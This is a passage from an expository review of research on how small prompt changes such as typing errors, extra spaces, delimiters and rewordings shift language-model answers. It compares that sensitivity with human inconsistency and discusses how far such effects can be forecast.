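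The researchers checked that the riskiest of these changes left the questions answerable. They used a language model to judge 2,400 altered questions, and it flagged only five as having lost crucial information. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 94% of the cases that both examined. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points averaged over the six tests. Before the changes, accuracy was 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 74.0% for GPT-5.

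| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Common function words removed | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Words merged | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Words split | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Spaces at both ends | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| New lines at both ends | +1.0 | −0.1 |
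| Augmentation, worst of three kinds | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| Paraphrase, worst of three kinds | −0.4 | −5.7 |

Extra spaces harmed Claude Opus 4.5's performance more than typing errors did, even though the spaces left every word correctly spelled. Both changes were heavy. The software selected each word for typing errors with a probability of one half, and it inserted up to ten spaces after about one character in ten. A user hitting the space bar twice would disturb the text much less. Padding had little effect on either commercial model, but quotation marks lowered the small Llama 3.1 model's score by 21.6 points.

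Rewording the question hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5 or the open models, which is surprising because a paraphrase changes more of the text than a few spaces do. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have rewritten the questions in standard language that models handle easily. If so, the results understate how much human rephrasing changes models' answers.

The effects can be much larger when changes occur together. Pairs of changes reduced the MMLU accuracy of one small Qwen model by up to about 45 points. On tasks that require writing, a model can also copy the errors into its output. Word-level changes cut the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on programming problems from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because it copied broken words such as "numbe r" into its code, which then wouldn't run even if its logic was right. Copying doesn't explain the model's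 losses in school arithmetic, where padding alone reduced its accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5%.

*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of the variation in correctness comes from the prompt. Suppose a model answers four questions in ten versions each. It gets two right in every version, one wrong in every version, and the last right in five versions. Overall it is right 62.5% of the time, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only the last question's results vary between versions. Their variance is 0.25, and averaging over the four questions gives a prompt part of 0.0625. The remaining 0.172 is the item part, which reflects stable differences in difficulty between questions. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total, which is 27% here.

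Prompt changes accounted for about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are shares of the variance, not the proportion of answers that changed. A model that gets nearly everything right has little total variance, so a few reversals can make up a large share of it. The share due to prompt changes also depends on which changes the researchers chose, and harsher ones would raise it.

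The researchers ran each prompt only once, so the part of the variation attributed to the prompt includes random variation between runs and is an upper limit. They used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and in that mode it was less accurate on unaltered questions than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 81.5%, so the test doesn't show GPT-5 at its best. The test also doesn't establish that GPT-5 is more brittle than Claude Opus 4.5, because their 95% confidence intervals for word-level changes overlap, at 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude.

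In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced the effect of messy input, even though it lets a model restate the question in clean language before answering. Typing errors, missing function words and extra spaces lowered accuracy by 2.79 points when the model answered directly and by 2.38 points when it reasoned step by step. They also slightly reduced the quality of the reasoning, as rated by another model. The analysis covered one model prompted to reason, and models trained to reason for thousands of tokens may behave differently.

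### Judges reading untidy text

*When Noise Fabricates Bias*, from September 2026, used milder disturbances and newer models. Model judges read responses to questions that invite a stereotype, such as who lacked stamina when two employees worked a double shift and one was exhausted by noon. Each judge decided whether a response pointed to the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then added noise to the response at a level they consider realistic, such as typing errors in three words out of ten, and compared the judge's verdicts on the clean and noisy text.

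| Judge | Release | Flip rate across five kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | June 2026 | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1.7% to 2.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 2.5% to 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 4.3% to 12.3% |

The most robust judge, Gemma 4, is not much larger than the least robust one, which suggests that recent training matters more than size. But the study includes only one model from each family, so it can't separate the effects of training and size. The text alone causes Gemma 4's and Llama's flips, while the servers may cause some of GPT-5.4's.

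The fragile judges' reversals mostly went in one direction. With typing errors, Llama changed its verdict from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times and changed it the other way only twice. An imbalance like this is partly bias, and averaging over many misspelled posts wouldn't remove it. An organisation that used Llama to measure stereotyping on a forum would overestimate it. GPT-5.4 changed from "neither" to a person 30 times and the other way 24 times, a difference compatible with chance.

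The researchers suggest that a judge must take in the whole passage to answer "neither", while a single legible fragment can be enough to point to a person. They didn't test this directly, and no people judged the noisy texts for comparison. They also turned off the reasoning modes of Qwen3 and Gemma 4, so the flip rates describe verdicts given without extended reasoning.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

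A model's recorded answer can change even when the model would say the same thing. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. One common scoring method compares how probable each answer option is as a continuation of the prompt and records the most probable one, without letting the model write an answer. If the model would have begun with "The correct answer is," the letters A to D may all have tiny probabilities, and their order may mean little. Another method searches the model's written answer for a fixed pattern, so it can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form.

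Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six tests with 12 prompt templates. They scored the responses both with the usual methods and with a language model that judged whether each response matched the right answer. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with the usual scoring and 0.005 with the model judge. The model judge also made the ranking of four open models much more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean that the order never changed. On a mathematics test, the usual scoring software checks whether two expressions are algebraically equivalent, and its scores were about as stable as the model judge's.

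The objection applies directly to the delimiter study. Su and colleagues scored the open models, including the same Gemma 2, by comparing probabilities. For GPT-4o they extracted answers from written text, and they had to replace the original filter because it extracted some answers incorrectly. Extraction errors could therefore explain some of the large drop in GPT-4o's score when the delimiter was a question mark. Rescoring the full responses would show whether they do.

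Scoring is a less convincing explanation for the newer results. The judges in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* replied with a single number, and fewer than 0.04% of the replies were unreadable to the software. The reasoning analysis in *Brittlebench* excluded every question with an unreadable answer, and accuracy still fell by 2.79 points without reasoning.

The evidence from Hua and colleagues is also narrower than their title suggests. They had GPT-4o make their templates by rewording the instructions and changing the answer format, so they didn't test single characters, extra spaces or typing errors. Accuracy can stay stable even when individual answers change. People checked the responses to 50 questions from each test and found that 73% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 52% did.

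That leaves 27% of questions on which at least one template changed the result. The 12 templates form 66 pairs. On each of these questions, 11 pairs conflict if one template disagrees with the rest, and 36 conflict if the templates split evenly. Two randomly chosen templates would therefore give different results on 4.5% to 14.7% of all questions. This is roughly the range of the more fragile judges in the noisy-text study, and it comes from the scoring method that makes models look most stable.

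A scoring artifact can also have consequences outside a benchmark. Lin's depression ratings, for example, came directly from the probabilities of the answer options. If a bank's software reads loan decisions the same way, the applicant gets the decision the software records, even if the model would have written something else. The bank could reduce this risk by letting the model write a full answer and checking what the answer means.

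## Whether people really ignore what models react to

The claim that models react to things people ignore requires evidence about both models and people. Experiments on delimiters and damaged words support the idea that models react to features such as unusual separators and typing errors. Researchers have often taken it for granted that people don't react to the same features, since everyone has read past a misprint without noticing it.

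Assumptions about how people differ from models can be wrong. Earlier research had found that models did surprisingly well when their instructions had nothing to do with the task, which could suggest that models don't use instructions as people do. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave people irrelevant instructions too. The people ignored them and also did well, so the study didn't find the supposed difference on this point.

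Human sensitivity is also harder to measure than a model's. The bank clerk who approves the same file 70% of the time will contradict herself on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs of readings, even if nobody changes the file. Suppose typing errors raise this to 49%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 790 pairs of readings with the errors and as many without. A small study that finds no effect on people may have missed a real one. If a model decodes greedily and its arithmetic is fixed, a single changed answer proves that the change in the text caused it. Models may therefore look more sensitive than people partly because their reactions are easier to detect.

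Three experts compared original and altered questions for *Brittlebench*, and their ratings agreed 89% of the time. Such a check can show that an altered question keeps its meaning, but not that people would ignore the change, because someone who sees only the altered version may still answer it differently.

### Scrambled letters in survey questions

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, compared models with known patterns in human survey answers. They built 2,578 pairs of questions from a US opinion survey. In 739 pairs, the altered version used one of five changes that shift people's answers:

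- It invited agreement, as in "Wouldn't you agree that...", because people tend to agree with statements.
- It replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden" or made a similar swap, which can change answers even though the two mean the same.
- It reversed the order of the options. In written surveys, people favor options near the top.
- It added "don't know" to a scale with a middle option, which draws some people without an opinion away from the middle.
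- It removed the middle option, which pushes people toward mild agreement or disagreement.

The other 1,839 pairs differed only in their letters. The researchers replaced occasional letters, swapped two letters inside longer words, or shuffled every letter except the first and last. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation then answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1.

None of the nine models reproduced all five human patterns, and all of them shifted significantly when only the letters changed. Llama 2 70B, the model closest to the human pattern, still shifted in three of the five groups of questions. Further training on human feedback seemed to increase these shifts. The chat version of a Llama 2 model shifted more than the basic version in 23 of the 29 comparisons where the letter changes significantly affected both.

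However, no people answered the altered questions. Tjuatja and colleagues relied on earlier research, including Graham Rawlinson's work on how letter position affects word recognition. Recognizing words is only part of answering a survey question. One scrambled question asks whether "pvarite citziens sluhod be aewolld to piolt derons" near people's homes. Most readers can probably work it out, but a hurried respondent might guess or pick the first option. Even giving people the same test would measure only average shifts, and individual changes can cancel out in an average.

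Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They gave people and models the same text-classification tasks and varied the instructions for both. Typing errors and reversed label order affected the distribution of people's judgments less than that of models' judgments. Both groups became more brittle when they substituted other labels or changed the labels' format. The result supports the claim about typing errors only as a difference in degree, because people reacted less than models did but may still have reacted.

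### Pronoun puzzles with new names

An older experiment tested people and models on Winograd schemas before and after changes to whole words and sentences. Winograd schemas are short puzzles in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," for example, "he" must be Sid. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, altered 285 puzzles in up to seven ways without changing the right answer. Three crowd workers answered each altered puzzle, and their majority vote counted as the human answer.

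On average, the changes lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points for people and by 1.3 to 5.2 points for three early language models, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. By this measure, people and models were about equally sensitive. But people gave the same answer to the original and altered puzzle 94% of the time, compared with 75% to 81% for the models.

The two results are compatible because switches from wrong to right can offset switches from right to wrong. Each puzzle has two possible answers, so every switch is one or the other. BERT switched on about 19% of puzzles and lost 1.3 points of accuracy, so roughly 10% went from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right. People switched on about 6%, with roughly 5% going from right to wrong and 1% the other way. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same after each change.

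| Change | People | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 97 | 89 | 82 | 91 | 96 |
| Singular or plural | 95 | 69 | 69 | 77 | 94 |
| Gender | 93 | 88 | 66 | 61 | 97 |
| Passive voice | 91 | 80 | 70 | 79 | 91 |
| Added relative clause | 91 | 84 | 78 | 84 | 92 |
| Added adverb | 96 | 92 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
| Synonyms or other names | 96 | 68 | 71 | 69 | 96 |

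People were least consistent when a passive verb or an extra clause made a sentence harder to follow. The models without extra training had more trouble with substitutions that leave the sentence no harder to read. Changing the names Sid and Mark to John and Jad gives a reader no reason to change the answer. People rarely changed theirs, but these models did on about 30% of such puzzles. This experiment tested people as well as models, and here the claim that people ignore such changes held.

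The human figures call for some caution, partly because a majority vote of three is steadier than one person's answer. Some changes also did more than the researchers intended. Linguistics students re-examined 99 puzzles that the crowd majority had answered wrongly. They judged ten too ambiguous to solve and correctly answered 67 of the other 89, so inattention probably explains many of the crowd's errors.

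People also slowed down when a puzzle was changed, which their answers didn't show. They took an average of 15.3 seconds for an original puzzle, 17.8 with an added clause and 19.6 when the number of people in it changed. Someone with enough time can handle such a change and still give the same answer. Under time pressure, the extra effort might cause mistakes, but the experiment didn't test this.

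The last column of the table comes from a version of RoBERTa trained on about 40,000 similar puzzles. It kept 95% of its answers, about as many as people did. People needed no such training, but the result shows that a language model can be consistent in this way.

### Extra spaces in messages to a doctor

The best-known evidence on the effects of spacing and spelling in realistic texts comes from medicine. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and three other models reply to patients' questions from 61 cancer cases and 147 Reddit posts. One of the four, Llama 3 8B, also read all the replies and recorded whether each advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic, or have a test or referral. The researchers altered the messages in nine ways, measured how often the advice changed, and subtracted the rate at which it changed when the models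 answered an unaltered message again.

The advice about managing at home was the most sensitive. Beyond ordinary variation between runs, typing errors changed it in 7.0% of cases, extra spaces in 6.4% and colorful language in 12.9%. The reported average effect is about 7 to 9%. Extra spaces changed the advice about visiting a clinic in only 0.9% of cases and had no significant effect on the advice about tests and referrals.

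The 7 to 9% figure counts changes in both directions, though *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, from MIT News, describes it as an increase in advice to manage at home. Gourabathina and colleagues report that the shift toward managing at home was about 5%. With typing errors, it was only 1.0%, with a margin of error of 2.6, so the errors made the advice less consistent without clearly pushing it either way. With extra spaces, it was 3.6%, with a margin of error of 2.7, which suggests some bias as well as noise.

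Overall accuracy on the patient messages didn't change, though the models wrongly told patients to manage at home more often. In a separate test, the models had to name the disease in 1,333 written cases. Typing errors reduced their accuracy by 7.0 points and extra spaces by 8.7.

None of this shows how doctors would respond to the altered messages, because the doctors' judgments used as the standard were about the original messages. MIT News reports that follow-up work found that "these same changes" don't affect clinicians' accuracy. That work appears to be Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), *The MedPerturb Dataset*, which does compare people with models. But the researchers didn't test typing errors or extra spaces, they didn't score anyone's accuracy, and their 36 human readers were medical students. The MIT News statement therefore goes well beyond the published comparison.

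### What the medical students reacted to

MedPerturb turned 200 medical cases into 800 texts. Some texts swap or remove the patient's gender, or make the patient sound uncertain or more expressive. Others present the case as a conversation or a summary. Four models and three students per text answered the same yes-or-no questions about home care, clinic visits and further tests. No student saw two versions of one case, so the students' answers to two versions can differ because of the students as well as the text.

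The researchers concluded that changes to gender and style affected models more than students, while changes to format affected students more. For gender and style, they used mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original text helps to predict the answer to the altered one. A judge who nearly always gives the same answer scores low on this measure, even if altering the text never changes the answer. For example, a model that recommends home care in 2% of cases and never changes an answer scores 0.14 bits. A group of people who recommend home care in 40% of cases and change one answer in five, equally often in each direction, scores 0.26 bits. The models in the study recommended home care in almost no cases and tests in almost all, so some of their apparent instability may come from the measure.

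Other results suggest that the students reacted strongly to style. The majority of students and the majority of models agreed about home care for 38% of the original cancer messages and 94% of the colorful versions. Most of the models almost never recommended home care for cancer patients, so agreement mainly depended on how often the students rejected it too. These figures imply that students recommended home care for about 60% of the original messages and hardly any of the colorful ones. Gourabathina and colleagues also attribute the rise in agreement mainly to fewer recommendations of home care and more of tests and other resources.

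The students may have had good reason to change their answers. In one original message, a woman receiving chemotherapy writes that she almost passed out that morning and asks what she can do to feel better. In the colorful version, she is "seriously worried" and asks whether she should go to the emergency room. In the uncertain version, she adds that it could be nothing and suggests it might be low blood pressure. Besides changing the tone, these versions tell the reader how urgent the patient thinks her problem is and what might explain it.

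Summaries raise a similar problem, because the software that wrote them sometimes changed the facts. In one example, a 45-year-old man with a rash became "a patient" with no stated age or sex, who confirmed having no known allergies, though the original doesn't mention allergies. The students recommended home care over 30% more often for summarized cases than for the originals, while the models' averages hardly changed, but the students may have been responding to changed facts as well as to format.

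The instructions also differed. The students saw three worked examples, two of which recommended home care, including one for a woman with advanced skin cancer. They also saw a note explaining that a patient could manage at home and also visit a clinic. The models' prompts contained neither. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) describes the same problem in research on complex sentences, where people had received instructions and substantial training and models had received none. In the medical study, the difference in instructions may help explain why students recommended home care more often than the models. It may also have affected the comparison of stability, because mutual information depends on how often each answer occurs.

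### Form that carries a message and form that doesn't

People have good reason to respond to the form of a text when it carries information. An expressive message can signal urgency, and a label such as "severe" suggests a different standard from "3". A wide gap before "don't know" on a questionnaire can show respondents that this answer isn't part of the scale. A doctor who receives a message garbled by typing errors from a usually articulate patient might suspect a stroke. A model that responds to such signals isn't necessarily making a mistake.

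Other features carry no information about the case, such as whether a comma or a new line separates two examples in a prompt. It is more plausible that people ignore these, but they don't ignore all of them. Survey options mean the same in reverse order, yet people still favor those near the top. Some rewordings also affect both people and models. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring the clauses of a prompt shifted a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference. The researchers compare this to findings from survey research that people also answer equivalent questions differently.

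The texts that models label inconsistently also overlap with those that people find difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) varied the prompts for labeling tasks and compared the models' labels with those of three human coders. A model's labels generally changed more from prompt to prompt when the coders disagreed about the text, although the strength and even the direction of this relationship varied by model. Some reversals therefore affect texts on which two people might have disagreed anyway, even if neither would have paid attention to the feature that changed the model's answer.

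The claim is most secure for changes that people can't see, because no test is needed to show that people don't react to them. A space at the end of a line is invisible on paper, and web pages normally display several spaces in a row as one, so a doctor reading messages in a browser might never see the extra spaces that a model receives. In the experiments with OLMo 2, the text itself stayed the same, and dividing it into tokens differently changed the model's answers.

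People reacted less than models to typing errors in instructions and to new names in puzzles, but this does not show that they ignored these changes. None of these studies tested people on the delimiter prompts or the patient messages with extra spaces. The medical students' answers contradict the idea that people look past tone and format to the facts.

The invisible changes also make an inconsistency harder for an institution to investigate. If two clerks disagree about a loan, their manager can ask each what in the file persuaded them. If a model approves one copy of the file and rejects another because of a space at the end of a line, the manager can compare the printouts word by word and find no difference.

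## How far anyone can foresee which change will matter

The manager with two matching printouts could find the extra space if she knew to look for spaces. Whether she could have known that depends on what she was trying to predict. It is easy to predict that some decisions will change when the wording does. It is harder to predict which kind of change will do the most damage, for example whether typing errors are worse than extra spaces. It is hardest to predict which applicant's decision will flip, and in which direction.

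Human noise is also unpredictable in individual cases. Nobody at a hospital can say which scan a tired radiologist will misread. Unpredictability sets models apart only if people are worse at foreseeing which kinds of change matter to a model, or if what they learn about one model is a poor guide to the next. Knowing about tiredness is useful because tiredness affects nearly everyone on the staff. But some human noise is specific to one person, so a manager who discovers that one clerk dislikes irregular incomes has learned nothing about the other clerks.

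Lessons from testing one copy of a model apply to every copy of that version, apart from variation caused by sampling and the servers. It is an open question whether they also hold for a different model, task or wording.

### Small format changes that don't add up

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied this with a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt layouts a person might plausibly choose. In the layout "Passage: ... || Answer: ...", the words "Passage" and "Answer" are descriptors, each followed by a colon, and two vertical bars separate the fields. The rules allow changes to the separators, the capitalization and the numbering of answer options (such as A, 1 or I), but not to the descriptors. Layouts that differ only in these ways count as equivalent, so nobody has to judge whether a rewording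 kept the meaning.

The researchers tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models, all now old, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Format had a moderate effect on most tasks and a very large effect on a few. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, but the gap reached 76 points for one Llama 2 model on one task. For GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

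To test whether the effects of small changes add up, the researchers changed one feature of a format and then made one more change, giving three formats to compare. If two different features had separate effects that added together, the second change would move accuracy in the same direction as the first about half the time. If the three accuracies were unrelated numbers, this would happen a third of the time, because only two of their six possible orders are a steady rise or a steady fall. It happened in 32.4% of cases for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others, so someone improving a prompt step by step would have had no reason to expect one improvement to lead to another.

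Part of this disorder may come from the scoring. The test counted an answer as correct only if the model's text began with the expected words. Under this scoring, 24% of single changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% when software compared the probabilities of the answer options. Small differences are also uncertain because the test used 250 questions per format.

The same format change could raise accuracy under one scoring method and lower it under another. One task asked which of four types of stereotype a passage contained. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when software compared probabilities, but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% when software read the model's written answer.

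The effects of some formatting features were easier to predict than others. The researchers ran 500 formats on each of 31 tasks and checked whether a single feature separated good formats from bad ones regardless of the rest of the layout. The separator after the descriptor did so in 43% of the tasks by a lenient criterion and 22% by a strict one. The figures for capitalization were 3% and 0%. A prompt writer with time for only one experiment should therefore vary the separators, although even these often gave no clear signal.

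Findings about formats carried over poorly between models. If one format beat another on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it also did so on the 13-billion-parameter version in 57% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 56% for Llama 2 and Falcon, and 61% for Falcon and the same model after further training to follow instructions. These figures correspond to rank correlations of 0.12 to 0.22 (the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree). Many formats probably perform almost equally well, and the order of such pairs is random, so the figures may understate how well large differences carry over. But the delimiter results for newer models also suggest that findings carry over poorly, since the exclamation mark worked well for three of them but was among the worst choices for GPT-4o.

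### Forecasts from the wording alone

A forecast is most useful if it comes before the model has run. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) introduces PromptSET, a dataset for testing such forecasts. The researchers drew 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Language models wrote nine rewordings of each question, and the researchers recorded which versions the models answered correctly. They then tested how well several programs could predict from the wording alone whether the answer would be right.

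On TriviaQA, the best program was right about 66% of the time, while always predicting failure would have been right slightly more than half the time. On HotpotQA, the published precision and recall figures imply that the models answered only about 11% of the prompts correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right about 89% of the time. The most accurate program did worse, at 71%, and when it predicted success, it was right about one time in five.

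Even the TriviaQA result probably overstates how well the programs predicted the effect of wording. A program that identifies a hard question can correctly predict failure for all ten versions without using any of the differences between them. A stricter test would use only questions that the model answered correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others, and measure how well the program predicts which wordings get correct answers. However, the best programs used BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a stronger forecaster might do better.

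### Measures taken inside the model

Other researchers look for the causes of sensitivity inside the model. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers and computes the probability of the next token from it. For a small change in the list, the resulting change in a function can't be much larger than the function's steepness multiplied by the distance between the old list and the new one. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply this principle, a first-order Taylor expansion, to two wordings of the same prompt:

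|change in log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖ (approximately)

Here p is the probability of the right answer, ‖g‖ is the steepness of log p at the first wording, and ‖Δh‖ is the distance between the two lists. With a steepness of 0.02 and a distance of 5, log p could change by at most about 0.1, so a probability of 0.52 would stay between 0.47 and 0.57. If 0.52 is the probability of "approve" in the loan example, this range includes values at which the model would reject the applicant. A reversal is therefore possible, but we can't tell from the bound whether one will happen.

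In practice, the bounds can be much looser. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near 0 to about 70 as they passed through the model's layers. At such distances, the terms the approximation leaves out may matter too. The distance seems to be part of the cause of sensitivity, because sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer.

The bound comes too late to serve as a forecast, because measuring the distance between the two wordings requires running both through at least part of the model, and running them to the end would reveal both answers. The calculation also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which providers of commercial models generally don't give.

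The distances are more useful for comparing kinds of change. On everyday instructions given to Qwen1.5 4B, typing errors moved the internal numbers the most, followed by formatting slips and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu's explanation is that paraphrases keep more of the original tokens than typing errors do. This order may not hold for larger models. In *Brittlebench*, extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy more than typing errors did, although that test didn't measure internal numbers and applied the changes in different amounts.

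The part of the prompt that mattered most also changed with model size. In the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, small models were more sensitive to a changed word in the second half of the template, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was more sensitive to one in the first half. The older GPT-2 and Pythia families showed no such shift. A rule about which part of the prompt matters most, learned on a small model, could therefore fail on a larger one from the same family.

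Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measure how combinations of words contribute to an answer. In "He is a green hand," for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. To isolate such effects, the researchers hide the words in every possible combination and record the model's score each time. Ten words require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs for each format. They then compare a combination's effect under one format, a, with its effect under another, b:

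|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2)

In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the combined effect of "lay" and "eggs" changed from 0.6242 to 0.6076 between two formats, for a score of 0.03. The combined effect of "NOT," "lay," "eggs" and "dogs" changed from 0.5175 to −0.0594, for the maximum score of 2. The average scores of 50 open models ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3.

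This measure ranks models, but only after very many runs, and it doesn't predict which answers will flip. Qin and colleagues found four factors associated with lower sensitivity that an operator can know in advance: training to follow instructions, larger size within a model family, an architecture that uses all the model's parameters for every token, and worked examples in the prompt. None of these removes sensitivity entirely. Sclar and colleagues had found wide gaps between prompt formats even in larger models, in instruction-trained ones, and with more examples.

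In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the important word combinations had unstable effects even when the model's answer stayed the same. An answer that doesn't change under one format change may therefore be close to changing under another, though the researchers didn't test this directly.

### Close cases

A single run on the original text can show which cases are at risk. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on French texts, which they edited by leaving out apostrophes, removing accents or adding keyboard errors. For each original text, they calculated the margin between the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers, then sorted the correctly answered texts into four groups by margin.

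In all six models, the group with the smallest margins had the highest share of answers that turned wrong. This is consistent with greedy decoding, in which a small shift can reverse only a near-tie. An operator who can see the probabilities can therefore list the vulnerable cases before anyone alters a text, but can't tell from the margin which alteration will reverse the answer.

A clerk is more likely to change her mind next week about a file she found hard to decide than about an obvious rejection, and her manager can ask for a second opinion on the hard files. To the extent that a model's reversals also occur in close cases, people can foresee them in much the same way.

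An operator can also reduce the need for forecasts by cleaning up the text. Yu and colleagues ran the altered texts through a spelling and grammar checker before giving them to the models. For Qwen3-8B, the heavier alterations had lowered accuracy from 73.96% to 72.17%, and the checker raised it to 73.10%, recovering about half the loss. This works only for kinds of damage the operator has thought of.

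### Lessons that fail to carry over

A new version of a model can react very differently from the old one to the same change in its input. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, had 41 open models sort 500 voice-assistant commands into 60 types. Typing errors lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct by 11.7 points, but lowered that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is the same size, by only 1.3 points.

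Accuracy on clean text did not show which model would lose more to typing errors. Qwen2 sorted 71.8% of the clean commands correctly and Qwen2.5 only 62.4%, but with typing errors they fell to 60.1% and 61.1%. A company that chose Qwen2 for its accuracy would have lost the whole advantage once its users made typing errors. The test used only one random set of errors, so another set would give somewhat different figures, but the gap between the two losses was about 52 commands.

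Converting the commands to lower case had no effect on any of the 28 more accurate models. An effect of exactly zero in every model suggests that the commands were already in lower case, so the result may not show that the change is safe. In one of the tasks used by Sclar and colleagues, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy by 10 points.

Adding more errors to a text does not always lower a model's accuracy further. In the French study, the heavily altered texts kept every edit from the lightly altered ones and added more, yet Gemma-3-27B-it lost less accuracy with heavy keyboard errors than with light ones. It must have answered some texts wrongly with a few errors and correctly with those same errors plus others. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The probabilities that the model gave to the right answers did get worse with the heavier errors, and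 averaged over all types of alteration, they did so in all six models.

Even the direction of a change is hard to guess. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions and on paraphrases that had passed automatic checks for equal meaning. It compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all the wordings. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 79.2% by either measure, but the result differed on 9.7% of the problems. Since the accuracy was the same, half of these results, about 5% of all problems, changed from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

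A model that fails one wording of a question but passes another might do better if it reworded the question on its own. The researchers tried this with seven models on short factual questions, and six gave more correct answers. Most of the six also gave many more wrong answers, because they declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of the questions, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Having several wordings didn't enable the model to pick the one that worked.

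### Where people expect mistakes

Schneier and Sanders consider a broader kind of prediction, about which subjects a judge will get wrong. In their 2025 essay, they argue that human mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They argue that language models' mistakes are spread more evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats. If so, checking only a model's answers to difficult questions would miss many of its errors.

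The contrast between machine inconsistency and human noise isn't complete. People make bizarre mistakes too, though rarely. The wording of a question affects survey respondents as well as models. Models tend to fall back on familiar names, much as people overrate whatever comes easily to mind. Models can also lose track of material in the middle of a long document.

The evidence suggests that model errors cluster more than the essay allows. Yu and colleagues found them concentrated in close cases, and in *The Coin Flip Judge?* most of the reversals came from a minority of tasks. Ganesh and colleagues found that errors clustered by subject. For 21 of their 41 models, the most frequent error was mistaking a command to play music for a question about music. With 60 types of command, there are 3,540 ways to mistake one for another, so evenly spread errors would almost never produce this result.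 A person reading the two labels could have guessed that models would confuse them.

Other errors cluster where people wouldn't look. In the cipher test by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 usually failed to decode unlikely sentences, which would surprise someone who had watched it decode an ordinary one. The errors depended on how common the text was, which people don't normally use to judge how hard a cipher is.

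Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, for *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* Each example showed how people revised their expectations about one question after learning how someone or something had done on another. People generalized in consistent ways that software could learn to predict, but the language models' successes didn't follow the same pattern. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them with questions they got wrong.

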